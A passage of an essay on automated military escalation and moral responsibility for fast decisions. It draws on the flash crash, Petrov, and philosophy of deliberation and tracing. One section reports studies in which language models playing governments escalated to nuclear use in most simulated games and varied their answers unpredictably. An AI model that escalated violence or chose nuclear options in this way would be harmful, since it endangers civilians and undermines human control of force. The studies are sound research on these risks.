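3. South's satellites detect this. Fuelled aircraft look the same whether they are meant for defence or attack, so South's software reports a possible attack.
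4. South scatters its missile launchers so that one strike can't destroy them all.
5. North's software registers the movement, which is also what it would expect before an attack, and counts it as confirmation of the first warning.

United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* describes a similar loop, in which each side responds to what it predicts the other intends rather than to what the other has done. It doesn't cite a real case.

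The mistake is in the last step. Say South scatters its launchers 90% of the time when it is planning an attack and 10% of the time on an ordinary day. Seeing them move would then raise North's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to 50%. But North has just fuelled its aircraft, so this isn't an ordinary day. If that makes a peaceful South scatter its launchers 60% of the time, the correct estimate is only 14%.

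To estimate this correctly, North has to know the 60% figure, which depends on how South reacts to alarms. If North guesses 20% instead, its estimate is 33%. North can't find the true figure by thinking for longer, but it might if it had time to telephone South.

### When the loop settles and when it grows

A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on the other side's rule for reacting. Each side's readiness runs from 0 (peacetime) to 100 (ready to fire at once). North first raises its readiness by 10 points, and each side then raises its own by a fixed fraction of the other's last rise.

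| Move | Both fractions 0.5 | Both fractions 0.9 | Both fractions 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. North | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 2. South | +5 | +9 | +12 |
| 3. North | +2.5 | +8.1 | +14.4 |
| 4. South | +1.3 | +7.3 | +17.3 |
| 5. North | +0.6 | +6.6 | +20.7 |
| **Where North ends up** | **13** | **53** | **Passes 100 on move 9** |

If North's fraction is *n* and South's is *s*, the sequence settles when *n* × *s* is less than 1, and North ends up at 10 / (1 − *ns*). Otherwise it keeps growing. A side that reacts weakly can therefore offset one that reacts strongly. For example, with fractions of 1.5 and 0.5, the sequence settles with North at 40.

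But North knows only its own fraction. If that is 0.8, North ends up at 17 when South's is 0.5 and at 50 when South's is 1. If South's is 1.25 or more, the sequence never settles. North's planners can't tell which of these to expect by studying only their own software.

Speed determines how long people have to step in, although it doesn't appear in the formula. North takes more than a week to reach 100 at one move a day, which leaves time for telephone calls, but only about a minute and a half at one move every ten seconds.

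Real systems probably respond in jumps, ignoring small changes and reacting strongly to large ones. If so, a pair of systems that settled down in every peacetime exercise could still escalate out of control in a crisis.

People have sometimes broken a loop of military reactions by not responding. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in reply. He didn't know how worried Moscow was, and historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

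### The flash crash as an analogy

The best-known runaway loop between automated systems happened in a financial market. On 6 May 2010, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

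Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that fast automated traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have required selling about 2,430 more contracts in the next minute.

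According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Buyers came back and prices recovered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause for the recovery, though it has an interest in doing so. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule for individual shares that stops trading for five minutes after a 10% price swing.

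The crash shows that programs can each follow their owners' instructions and together produce something nobody wanted. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in war, because markets can recover in ways that armies can't. An exchange can pause all its traders at once, a low price attracts buyers who push it back up, and exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades after the crash. Nobody can pause two hostile armies or undo a missile strike, and a high alert doesn't attract anything that would lower it.

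### What Stanislav Petrov had time to consider

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received the Soviet Union's satellite warnings. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

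He had several reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected a missile until later. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders less time.

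Five minutes was evidently enough time for Stanislav Petrov to deliberate, partly because he had so few facts to weigh. His strongest reason for doubting the alarm was his belief that an American first strike would involve many more missiles, which the satellites could not confirm. That belief could have misled him, since an enemy hoping to kill the Soviet leadership first might begin with a handful of missiles, and he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He was responsible for reporting attacks and did not decide how to respond, so we can't know whether a different report would have led to war. But he did stop a false alarm before it could cause a Soviet alert that American satellites could detect.

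### Crises simulated with language models

Researchers have recently studied escalation by having language models play governments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. At nuclear levels, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the result and couldn't tell that it was an accident.

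In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession. The games also show how prediction can fail. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the number of turns was limited. In one of the limited games, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12, took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Someone who had studied only the open-ended games, for any length of time, would have misjudged how GPT-5.2 plays under a turn limit.

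The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that accidents could only make things worse and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports this too, and GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions in both of those wars. Still, the rule on accidents makes the models look somewhat more aggressive than their choices were.

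Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though threats were much more common.

Part of the gap exists because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, about 45% of games that long would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from rules that reward escalation and from players reacting to each other.

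For foresight, the most important result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In terms of the example above, such a system has no fixed fraction for an enemy to discover, and even its owner can't be sure what it will recommend.

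Humans also escalate in such exercises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Some of that drop may be because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round.

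Harm to civilians can also increase gradually during a conflict. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts, each with six countries and 14 turns. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall assigned a fixed number of deaths to each kind of target, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, so the rise reflects a shift towards deadlier targets.

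Some of this behaviour is easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) instructed a small model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, and its average escalation score fell by 57%. But the same model played all eight countries, so the instruction applied to every side, whereas a real government can adjust only its own software. In the earlier example, halving one fraction cuts the product in half, while halving both cuts it to a quarter.

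We can't infer from these experiments how likely real forces are to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the experiments provide data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions. They suspect that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats than about accepting defeat. Real warning systems also work from radar and satellite data rather than a written briefing and a menu of actions, and nobody in the simulations has anything to lose. The turn limits in Payne's games didn't shorten the models' time to think, so his results don't show the effect of haste.

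### Mistaken self-defence

If software wrongly reports an attack and a government responds with force, the government has struck first while believing it was striking back. Lawyers call this *putative self-defence*. Amoroso and colleagues note that scholars have studied it little, mostly in connection with cyberattacks, though a mistake in nuclear early warning would be far worse.

On a strict reading of the law, good faith doesn't make the strike lawful. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and none has occurred. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the necessity of force is an objective question, not one left to a state's own judgement. A more lenient view would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, as many countries' criminal law does when a person hits someone they mistook for an attacker.

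The mistake can at most excuse the leaders from blame. The strike is still wrong, because if the mistake justified it, the victims would arguably have no right to defend themselves, which is hard to accept when they have done nothing. The country under attack may then fire back in real self-defence, and the escalation continues with both sides believing they are in the right.

State practice hasn't resolved the question. The United States said it shot down Iran Air 655 in self-defence. In 1996 it settled Iran's case by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

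Leaders know that some alarms will be false, even though they can't foresee which ones. This knowledge can't always rule out the excuse of an honest mistake, because radars and human lookouts make mistakes too, and no state could then act on any warning. It is fairer to judge a government by what it knew about the error rate and what it did about it. With the rates used earlier for nuclear warning, about 99% of alarms are false, so leaders who fire on an alarm alone can't reasonably believe they are under attack. If an independent radar had confirmed the alarm, the mistake would be much easier to excuse.

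The same false alarm might excuse firing an interceptor but not nuclear retaliation, because the first would waste an interceptor and the second could kill millions. A government that decided years ago not to build the second radar may be to blame for that decision, even if its present leaders did their best (see "Responsibility that rests on decisions made earlier").

### When fast defence makes waiting safer

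Reacting at machine speed can also give people more time. Michael Raska, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects automated systems to intercept hypersonic missiles under rules people set in advance. There is a good argument that this could make states less inclined to strike first, though Raska doesn't discuss it.

Suppose South has 100 missile launchers and North fires one missile at each, with a 90% chance of destroying it. Only 10 launchers survive. If South needs 30 to deter North, its leaders are under pressure to fire as soon as they get a warning. With a defence that stops 80% of the incoming missiles, 82 launchers survive, so South's leaders can wait to find out whether the attack is real. The defence responds only to missiles in flight, so it doesn't react to North's alerts by raising South's alert level.

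The same defence can be dangerous if it protects North while South has none. North could destroy 90 of South's launchers in a first strike and then stop 8 of the 10 missiles South had left. Knowing this, South's leaders would have even more reason to fire early. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reflected this worry by limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to two small defended areas each, one around the capital and one around a missile field.

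Much therefore depends on whether a defence protects weapons or cities, and whether both sides have one. It also has to be reliable enough for leaders to stake their country on it. No one can test it against a real mass attack, so South's leaders might not trust the 80% figure enough to wait.

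## Whether a person can be responsible for an act without deliberating

Automated interceptors may give a country's leaders time to wait, but they don't help a gunner at a checkpoint who has two seconds to decide whether to fire. According to the pessimistic argument, responsibility requires anticipating consequences. If anticipating them requires deliberation, which she has no time for, the argument implies that she isn't responsible for whomever she hits. Philosophers were debating whether responsible action requires deliberation long before targeting systems existed.

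### The case for requiring reflection

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that a person acts for a reason only if they recognise it as a reason and that recognition moves them to act. In 1997 she imagined a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire for a drink and his belief that a pencil sharpener is in front of him cause the movement, but he isn't acting rationally. Conditioning him to use a drinks machine would get him a drink without making him any more rational. Korsgaard concludes that to act rationally he has to see for himself how the coin is connected to the drink. Otherwise the movement merely happens in him, and it would be strange to ask him to justify it.

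Military training can look similar. An army that drills recruits to shoot at a silhouette as soon as it pops up wants them to shoot without reflecting. If Korsgaard is right, a soldier who later shoots a person in this way may be no more answerable than the man with the coin.

On her view, people may still be responsible for some quick decisions, because recognising a reason may take only an instant. The gunner is hardest to hold responsible if recognition means stepping back from an impulse and asking whether to act on it, since two seconds is probably too short for that.

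### Aristotle on sudden acts

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thinks we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, which need not involve deliberation. He counts an act as voluntary if it starts in the person and she is aware of the particular circumstances. Choice is narrower because it requires deliberation, so he describes acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen.

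Showing that an act was voluntary doesn't settle whether someone is responsible for it, because Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily too, and nobody holds a dog fully responsible for biting. But he also writes that it takes a braver person to stay calm in a sudden alarm than in a danger she saw coming. She can meet an expected danger by calculation and rule, but a sudden act has to come from her character. On this view, we may learn more about a person from a quick decision than from a slow one.

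But Aristotle also noticed that professional soldiers can seem brave because they have experienced many false alarms, and that they run away when they are outnumbered. A quick response can therefore come from experience rather than character. The gunner had no time to prepare for this man at the checkpoint, but she had trained for months to deal with people like him, so her response may reveal as much about her instructors as about her.

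The requirement of awareness matters more for military cases. Aristotle lists what a person may fail to know, including whom he is acting on. In Greek legend, Merope mistook her son for an enemy, much as the captain of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter. Such ignorance makes an act involuntary if the person regrets it. Aristotle makes an exception for people who are to blame for their own ignorance, and mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk and laws that punished careless ignorance. By his standard, an inquiry should establish whether the gunner knew what she was shooting at and, if she didn't, whether that was her own fault, but it need not establish whether she deliberated.

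### The deliberation regress

Aristotle remarked that if we always deliberated, we would have to go on to infinity. In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed a similar thought into an argument, which Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, restates. It can be set out like this:

1. Suppose that people act for a reason only when they have deliberated first.
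2. Deliberating is itself something people do. An officer who deliberates asks herself a question, calls facts to mind and imagines what might follow.
3. She does these things for reasons. For example, she goes over the altitude reports in her mind because one of them surprised her.
4. By the first step, she must already have deliberated about whether to go over them.
5. She did that for reasons too, so she needed to deliberate even earlier, and so on without end.
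6. Nobody can finish an endless series of deliberations before acting, yet people do act for reasons.
7. So the supposition is false, and people do at least some things for reasons without deliberating first.

If deliberation starts by itself, as someone who rejects the third step could say, it can't supply the control that the gunner's trained impulse seemed to lack, because a thought that just occurs to her is no more her own doing than the impulse. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly objected to Korsgaard that recognizing a desire as a reason can just happen to someone, as the desire itself can.

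Korsgaard answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, guide anyone who acts at all, so nobody needs a further reason to follow them. This stops the regress only if people can follow a principle without first recognising it as a reason. If they can be active without reflecting, it's hard to see why a gunner couldn't respond to the sight of a child in the same way.

The regress argument shows that some unreflective acts are done for reasons, but it does not show that the gunner's act was one of them. It also does not excuse people from deliberating when they have time. A commander who orders a strike on impulse may be fully responsible for it, and may be to blame because he had hours to deliberate and did not.

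Philosophers who accept that people can act skilfully without deliberating disagree about whether such action involves reasons. In *Two Forms of Deliberation*, Janna van Grunsven compares the views of Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell. Dreyfus holds that skilled people respond to a situation directly, without reasons or self-awareness, as people in a lift spread out without thinking. McDowell agrees that a good person sees at once what a situation requires, but he thinks that seeing this is her reason for acting. Van Grunsven sides with McDowell, because it is unclear how we could hold people accountable for responses that reasons can't influence. Dreyfus cites evidence that athletes may throw worse when they pay attention to their hands, but she points out that this doesn't show they throw for no reason.

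A gunner who held fire could meet McDowell's standard by saying afterwards, "There was a child behind him." She would be giving her reason, even if she had not put it into words at the time. But people also invent reasons after the fact, so an inquiry needs a better test than her own account.

### Would she have held fire if she had seen a child?

Fischer and Ravizza (2012) offer such a test in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998. They say responsibility requires *guidance control*, which means the act comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* explains that the person need not have been able to do anything else. Suppose a hidden fault would have fired the gun if the gunner had not pulled the trigger. She could not have prevented the shot, but she may still be responsible for it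 because she pulled the trigger herself.

We apply the test by keeping the process the same (two seconds, the same screen, the same training) and changing the scene. For example, two gunners might each see a man lift a long tube onto his shoulder while their software draws a red box around him. Both fire, one because of what the man did and the other because the box appeared.

| Change to the scene | Gunner watching the man | Gunner watching for the box |
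| --- | --- | --- |
| A child stands next to him | Holds fire | Fires |
| He puts the tube down and raises his hands | Holds fire | Fires |
| The tube is plainly a rolled-up carpet | Holds fire | Fires |
| The box disappears, but he is aiming a launcher at her | Fires | Holds fire |

The gunner watching the man controlled what she did without deliberating, while the gunner watching for the box responded only to the software. Both had the same two seconds, so a lack of time can't explain the difference. Two seconds is more than eight times the average time people need to press a button when they see a signal, which leaves some time to notice a child. If the child had been behind a wall, both gunners would have fired, and the one watching the man could plead ignorance.

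The gunner watching for the box might hold fire if she saw her own brother, but that hardly shows that she responds to moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require people to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. They do not require people to act on those reasons nearly as reliably. One possible case in which the person would do so is enough. A stricter test might excuse a ruthless gunner who sees the child, understands why it matters and fires anyway. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* nevertheless argues that responsibility requires much stronger control than Fischer and Ravizza claim.

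An army could partly test this in a simulator by putting a child into one scene in 20 without warning. If a gunner holds fire in 19 out of 20 scenes with a child, that is better evidence than anything she could say at an inquiry, although she wasn't afraid for her life in the simulator.

The process that produces an act must also be the person's own, which *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes as seeing oneself as the agent of the resulting behaviour. An experienced gunner probably sees herself as the agent of what she does by drill, while a recruit in his first week may not.

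Habit is harder to classify. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) treats it as an exception to the common idea that freedom is the ability to do what one thinks one should. An analyst might click "approve" out of habit while believing that she ought to look at the picture first. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, her responsibility depends on whether anything in the picture would have stopped her.

### Whether acting without thinking deserves more credit

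Arridge goes further and argues that the best actions are spontaneous. His main example is Margot, who sheltered strangers and worked with the resistance against the Nazis. She said she had never thought about it or made a choice, and other rescuers said similar things.

Arridge argues that people deliberate only when they feel unsure what to do. Either they are right to feel unsure, because they lack the skill to respond well without thinking, or they have misjudged their own skill. In both cases they are less than fully expert, and he thinks the action that deserves the most credit is the one a full expert would perform. In his example, a man works out that he should save his drowning partner rather than a stranger, while a woman just jumps in and saves hers. Both do the right thing, but she seems to be the better partner.

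The philosopher Charlie Kurth objects that anxiety about a complex decision can show a proper concern for what is at stake. Arridge replies that Margot faced such decisions without feeling unsure, and that we should trust her over philosophers' intuitions. But her story is weak evidence for a general rule, because people who joined in a massacre might also say that they just did it. Arridge would answer that people deserve credit for acting spontaneously only when they respond to the right reasons, so spontaneity alone can't show that anyone acted well.

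He also seems to overlook uncertainty that has nothing to do with skill. An expert driver in thick fog is unsure what to do because she can't see the road. Arridge says experts also look for missing information spontaneously, as a parent checks the freezer for ice cream when a child comes home sad. But an officer with seven seconds to decide may have no way to find out whether a radar contact is an airliner, and she is right to be unsure however skilled she is.

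Arridge accepts that nobody is a complete expert and that ordinary people should often deliberate. He says that part of expertise is knowing when deliberation is needed. So even his view does not support training a unit's analysts never to hesitate.

### How observers judge a quick decision

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested how the speed of a decision affects people's judgments of the person who made it. They told 119 people about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided after long deliberation. People judged Justin's character to be worse than Nate's when both men kept the money, and better when both handed it in. They also thought Justin had been far more certain than Nate (6.2 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale), and this difference statistically accounted for the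 difference in the character ratings.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about a poor mother whose rich employer offered to triple her salary if he could adopt her son, although she suspected his motives. She took either three seconds or three days to answer. Students judged her more harshly for accepting in three seconds. They gave her slightly more credit for refusing in three seconds, but that difference was not statistically significant. So the evidence that speed makes a bad decision look worse is stronger than the evidence that it makes a good one look better.

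People apparently reason that someone who felt torn would have taken longer. That inference is reasonable for Justin, who had no time limit in the car park, but not for a lieutenant whose colonel allows her twenty seconds per target, because her speed reflects his deadline. Critcher and colleagues say that their studies don't cover people who have to decide quickly, and that observers might either excuse such people or think that haste had exposed their true character.

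This could mislead an inquiry. She may seem callous to someone who reads "approved after 18 seconds" in a log and doesn't know she had only 20. Using only two of those seconds would be stronger evidence of callousness, though she may just have been trying to clear a queue. In any case, Critcher and colleagues measured what observers think of a person's character, and observers can be wrong about how responsible the person is.

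### Trained judgement as a defence

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) applies the Aristotelian view to military AI. A system is opaque if its users can't see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Wood and Rebera argue that people can still use such a system responsibly if they have good character, trained intuition and at least basic knowledge of what it does. An operator can get to know a system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the small signs that it is near its limits.

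Wood and Rebera think people notice morally important things that targeting software misses. An enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine may be a legitimate target, but someone who sees him may have doubts about killing him. They say that nobody can write this sensitivity down as rules, and infer that AI systems can't have it. The inference is weak, because machine learning doesn't need written rules. Software can learn from examples, a little as Aristotle's pupil becomes good by practice. Their better point is that only a person can take responsibility for what happens.

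They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A tired or overloaded commander judges badly, so she should save her judgement for the decisions that need it most. She should use an opaque system only if she expects to run out of judgement otherwise, and only after considering more predictable software and help from other people. She might, for example, let a system launch interceptors by itself when an incoming missile meets conditions set beforehand. If she lacks the character to make such choices, her superiors should make them for her.

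To check whether a commander delegated too much, Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of her energy that runs from 100 to 0. If she handed tasks to a system, she should end the day close to 0, or else she delegated unnecessarily. This test seems too strict. Suppose she needs 80 units for a quiet day and 140 if the enemy opens a second front, and a system would save her 45 either way. Without the system, she can't cope with a second front. With it, she ends a bad day with 5 units left and a quiet day with 65. She fails the test on the quiet day, although she couldn't have known that morning that the enemy wouldn't open a second front. Tired people are also often poor judges of how tired they are, so she may misread her meter when it is low.

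### When the training itself goes wrong

All of this depends on soldiers already having good judgement. Aristotle thought that people become brave or just by repeatedly doing brave or just things. If he was right, soldiers lose that practice when machines act in their place. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2013 that autonomous systems could cause *moral de-skilling* in armed forces in this way. Elke Schwarz similarly claims that fast systems limit the capacities of moral agents.

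Suppose an officer used to judge 40 doubtful radar contacts a month, and software now settles 38 of them. She judges only the two it can't handle, which are probably the hardest, with a twentieth of her former practice. Wood and Rebera reply that their default keeps people practising, because people use the machine only when they have to. The default would help if armed forces followed it, but a department whose leader wants new models in use within 30 days of release is unlikely to. Wood and Rebera also admit they have no sure way to stop commanders from always delegating the same task and losing that skill.

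Soldiers can also get plenty of practice and learn the wrong thing. An analyst who learns what a rocket launcher looks like from thousands of pictures labelled by software will tend to share the software's mistakes. Say it mislabels ten out of 100 trucks as launchers. An analyst who learned from confirmed cases might miss two of those errors, while one who learned from the software might miss nine. She would feel confident, and her agreement would look like a second opinion, but it would add almost no evidence that the label was right. Intuition is reliable only if people get clear feedback on whether they were right, and her feedback comes from the system she is supposed to check.

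Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version. The model's users would then struggle, as an animal handler would if someone kept replacing the dog.

### Which fast decisions the defence covers

The case for responsibility without deliberation is strongest when events are too fast for deliberation but slow enough for a trained response, as with the ship's officer who has seven seconds to judge whether a contact is a missile. She can be responsible for firing if her training lets her respond to what matters, such as the contact climbing like an airliner. If the navy never trained her to recognise airliners, she may be excused because of her poor training rather than because she did not deliberate.

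Responsibility without deliberation covers less when an organisation causes the hurry, as with the analyst who has 20 seconds to approve a strike on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. She can respond to a school bus parked outside, and she may be to blame if she ignores it. But neither character nor training would let her see from the picture that families are sheltering inside. Someone would have to ask, and there was time to do so. Even people who admire spontaneous action think skill includes knowing when to stop and think. So her ability to act responsibly in 20 seconds doesn't justify imposing that limit.

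This argument fails when the machine acts before anyone can respond. When a rocket comes at a tank from 50 metres away, the tank's automatic defence has to fire before the crew could press a button, so their trained expectations play no part in the shot. The device may respond to some reasons, for instance by holding fire when it detects people nearby, but the crew aren't the ones responding. Aristotle compared a settled character to a thrown stone, which the thrower can't call back but could have chosen not to throw. If the crew are responsible for whomever their defence kills, it is because they switched it on (see "Responsibility that rests on decisions made earlier").

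## Responsibility that rests on decisions made earlier

If a tank's automatic defence system kills a bystander, whether the crew are to blame depends on what they knew, or should have known, when they switched it on and chose its settings.

### What a responsible person has to foresee

Philosophers disagree about how much the epistemic condition requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a *foresight view*, on which people are responsible only for consequences they expected, from a *foreseeability view*, on which they are also responsible for those they could reasonably have expected. Suppose a pilot skips her pre-flight checklist, never thinking of a crash, and the plane crashes. She is responsible on the foreseeability view but not on a strict foresight view. A few philosophers drop the requirement altogether, but without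 it the pilot might also be responsible for bankrupting an airline that she had good reason to think was financially sound.

The foresight view seems too lenient towards people who don't ask questions, because it makes an officer who never wonders about airliners less responsible for shooting one down than an officer who worries about them and takes the risk. The best defence of the view comes from a stricter theory, held by Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, that all blame traces back to a moment when somebody did what they consciously believed to be wrong. We can't choose what to believe, they argue, so ignorance is our fault only if we knowingly did something wrong that led to it. Such moments are rare or hard to identify, so these philosophers think we should revise most of our ordinary judgements of blame. On their theory, a colonel who sincerely believed that his twenty-second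 limit saved lives would probably be blameless.

The foreseeability view also has a problem, which Daniel Miller pointed out in 2017. Suppose an officer could have learned of a changed flight schedule by reading all 300 of the day's messages, but sensibly read only the urgent ones. She could have foreseen the danger, but did nothing wrong in missing it. If blameless ignorance excuses an act, it should also excuse the act's consequences. A better test is therefore what she *should* have foreseen, given her duties and her chances to find out, rather than what she could have.

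Haste makes this harder to judge. In one of Zimmerman's examples, Perry finds Doris trapped in a crashed car that he thinks may explode. He drags her out at once, which paralyses her. James Montmarquet blames Perry for carelessness, because he never considered that a hasty rescue might do more harm than good. But if the car really might have exploded, it's unclear how much longer Perry should have thought. A first-aid course a year earlier might have helped him more than another five seconds of thought.

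### The drunk driver and the air-defence officer

Philosophers call it *tracing* when they base responsibility for an act on an earlier choice. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, illustrate it with Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. By then his reflexes are so impaired that he can't avoid her. He is still responsible, because he controlled whether he got drunk and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, contrasts a driver like Dan with one whose new medicine has an unknown side effect. That driver is just as impaired but isn't to blame, because he had no warning when he took the medicine.

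Suppose that at 14:00 an officer sets her ship's automatic air defence to fire at slow aircraft as well as fast ones, because the enemy uses slow drones. At 19:40 the system shoots down a medical helicopter four seconds after detecting it.

| Setting | Her choice at 14:00 | What she could have found out then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | Fire without approval at anything flying low towards the ship | Medical helicopters also fly low |
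| Area | The whole northern sector | A hospital on that coast has a helipad |
| Duration | Six hours | Intelligence expects no attack after 17:00 |

Nobody could have intervened in those four seconds, but the officer had plenty of time at 14:00. A narrower sector or a three-hour limit would have saved the helicopter. If she had no good reason for the wider settings, she is to blame in much the same way as Dan.

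The officer's case differs from Dan's in two ways. First, nothing justifies getting drunk before driving, but switching on a ship's defence may save the crew. We therefore can't infer that she is to blame just because she foresaw a risk; we have to ask whether the settings were reasonable. Second, Dan is still driving when he hits the pedestrian, but the officer does nothing at 19:40. The missile is a delayed effect of what she did at 14:00, like the explosion of a time bomb, so we hardly need a special principle to connect her to it. Tracing matters more for a sailor at the console who has four seconds to use his veto, and who skipped the training that would have let him recognise a helicopter in time.

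Some philosophers think we never need tracing. Matt King, according to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. In American criminal law, as the army lawyer Dan Maurer explains in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a reckless person consciously disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. The officer was reckless if she knew about the helipad and ignored it, and negligent if she should have checked the map but didn't. Andrew Khoury goes further and holds that people are equally blameworthy whether or not the bad result happens. On his view, an officer who chose the same settings on a night when no helicopter flew deserves just as much blame, so a navy that agreed with him would also review settings after nights when nothing went wrong.

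### When nobody could have foreseen the later harm

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that people often seem responsible for harm they couldn't have foreseen when they made the relevant choice. In his example, Jeff decides at 15 to become more of a jerk because jerks seem popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off employees very rudely, and by then he is too insensitive to see anything wrong with it. Most people would blame him, but no 15-year-old foresees how he will one day dismiss his staff. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge it requires, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

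Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it was enough for Jeff to be able to foresee treating some people badly at some point because of the character he was acquiring. He didn't need to foresee the layoffs. They say something similar about Ruben, another of Vargas's characters, who comes home excited and slightly drunk from a football game, throws his niece into the air and drops her. Ruben could have known that he might drop her that day, even though he couldn't have known that he would. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a closer look at the epistemic condition makes tracing much less problematic.

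This reply fits the officer at 14:00. She didn't need to foresee that particular helicopter, only that civilian aircraft might fly low through the sector. But if we describe the harm too broadly, everyone meets the condition, because anyone who switches on a weapon can foresee that "something bad" may happen. A sensible test is whether the expectation would have given her a reason to do something differently. Expecting civilian helicopters along the coast would have given her a reason to narrow the sector, while expecting that something might go wrong wouldn't have given her a reason to take any particular precaution.

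Shabo thinks the reply may work for Jeff but not for people who change without ever deciding to. An analyst might check every image when she arrives at her unit. Because the software is nearly always right, she checks a little less each week, and after six months she approves whatever it proposes. There may be no day on which she should have seen this coming. Shabo tentatively suggests keeping the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving but dropping it for some cases in which a person's free acts add up over a long period. The analyst might then be to blame for what she has become, even though no particular choice explains it. Her commander has less excuse, because research on automation bias has made this decline in checking foreseeable to anyone who runs such a unit.

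### One mistake in 500

Suppose tests show that an air-defence system fires at the wrong object once in every 500 engagements, on average. A commander who activates it can't know in advance which engagements will be mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* engagements is 1 − (499/500)^*n*.

| Engagements | Chance of at least one mistake |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% |
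| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

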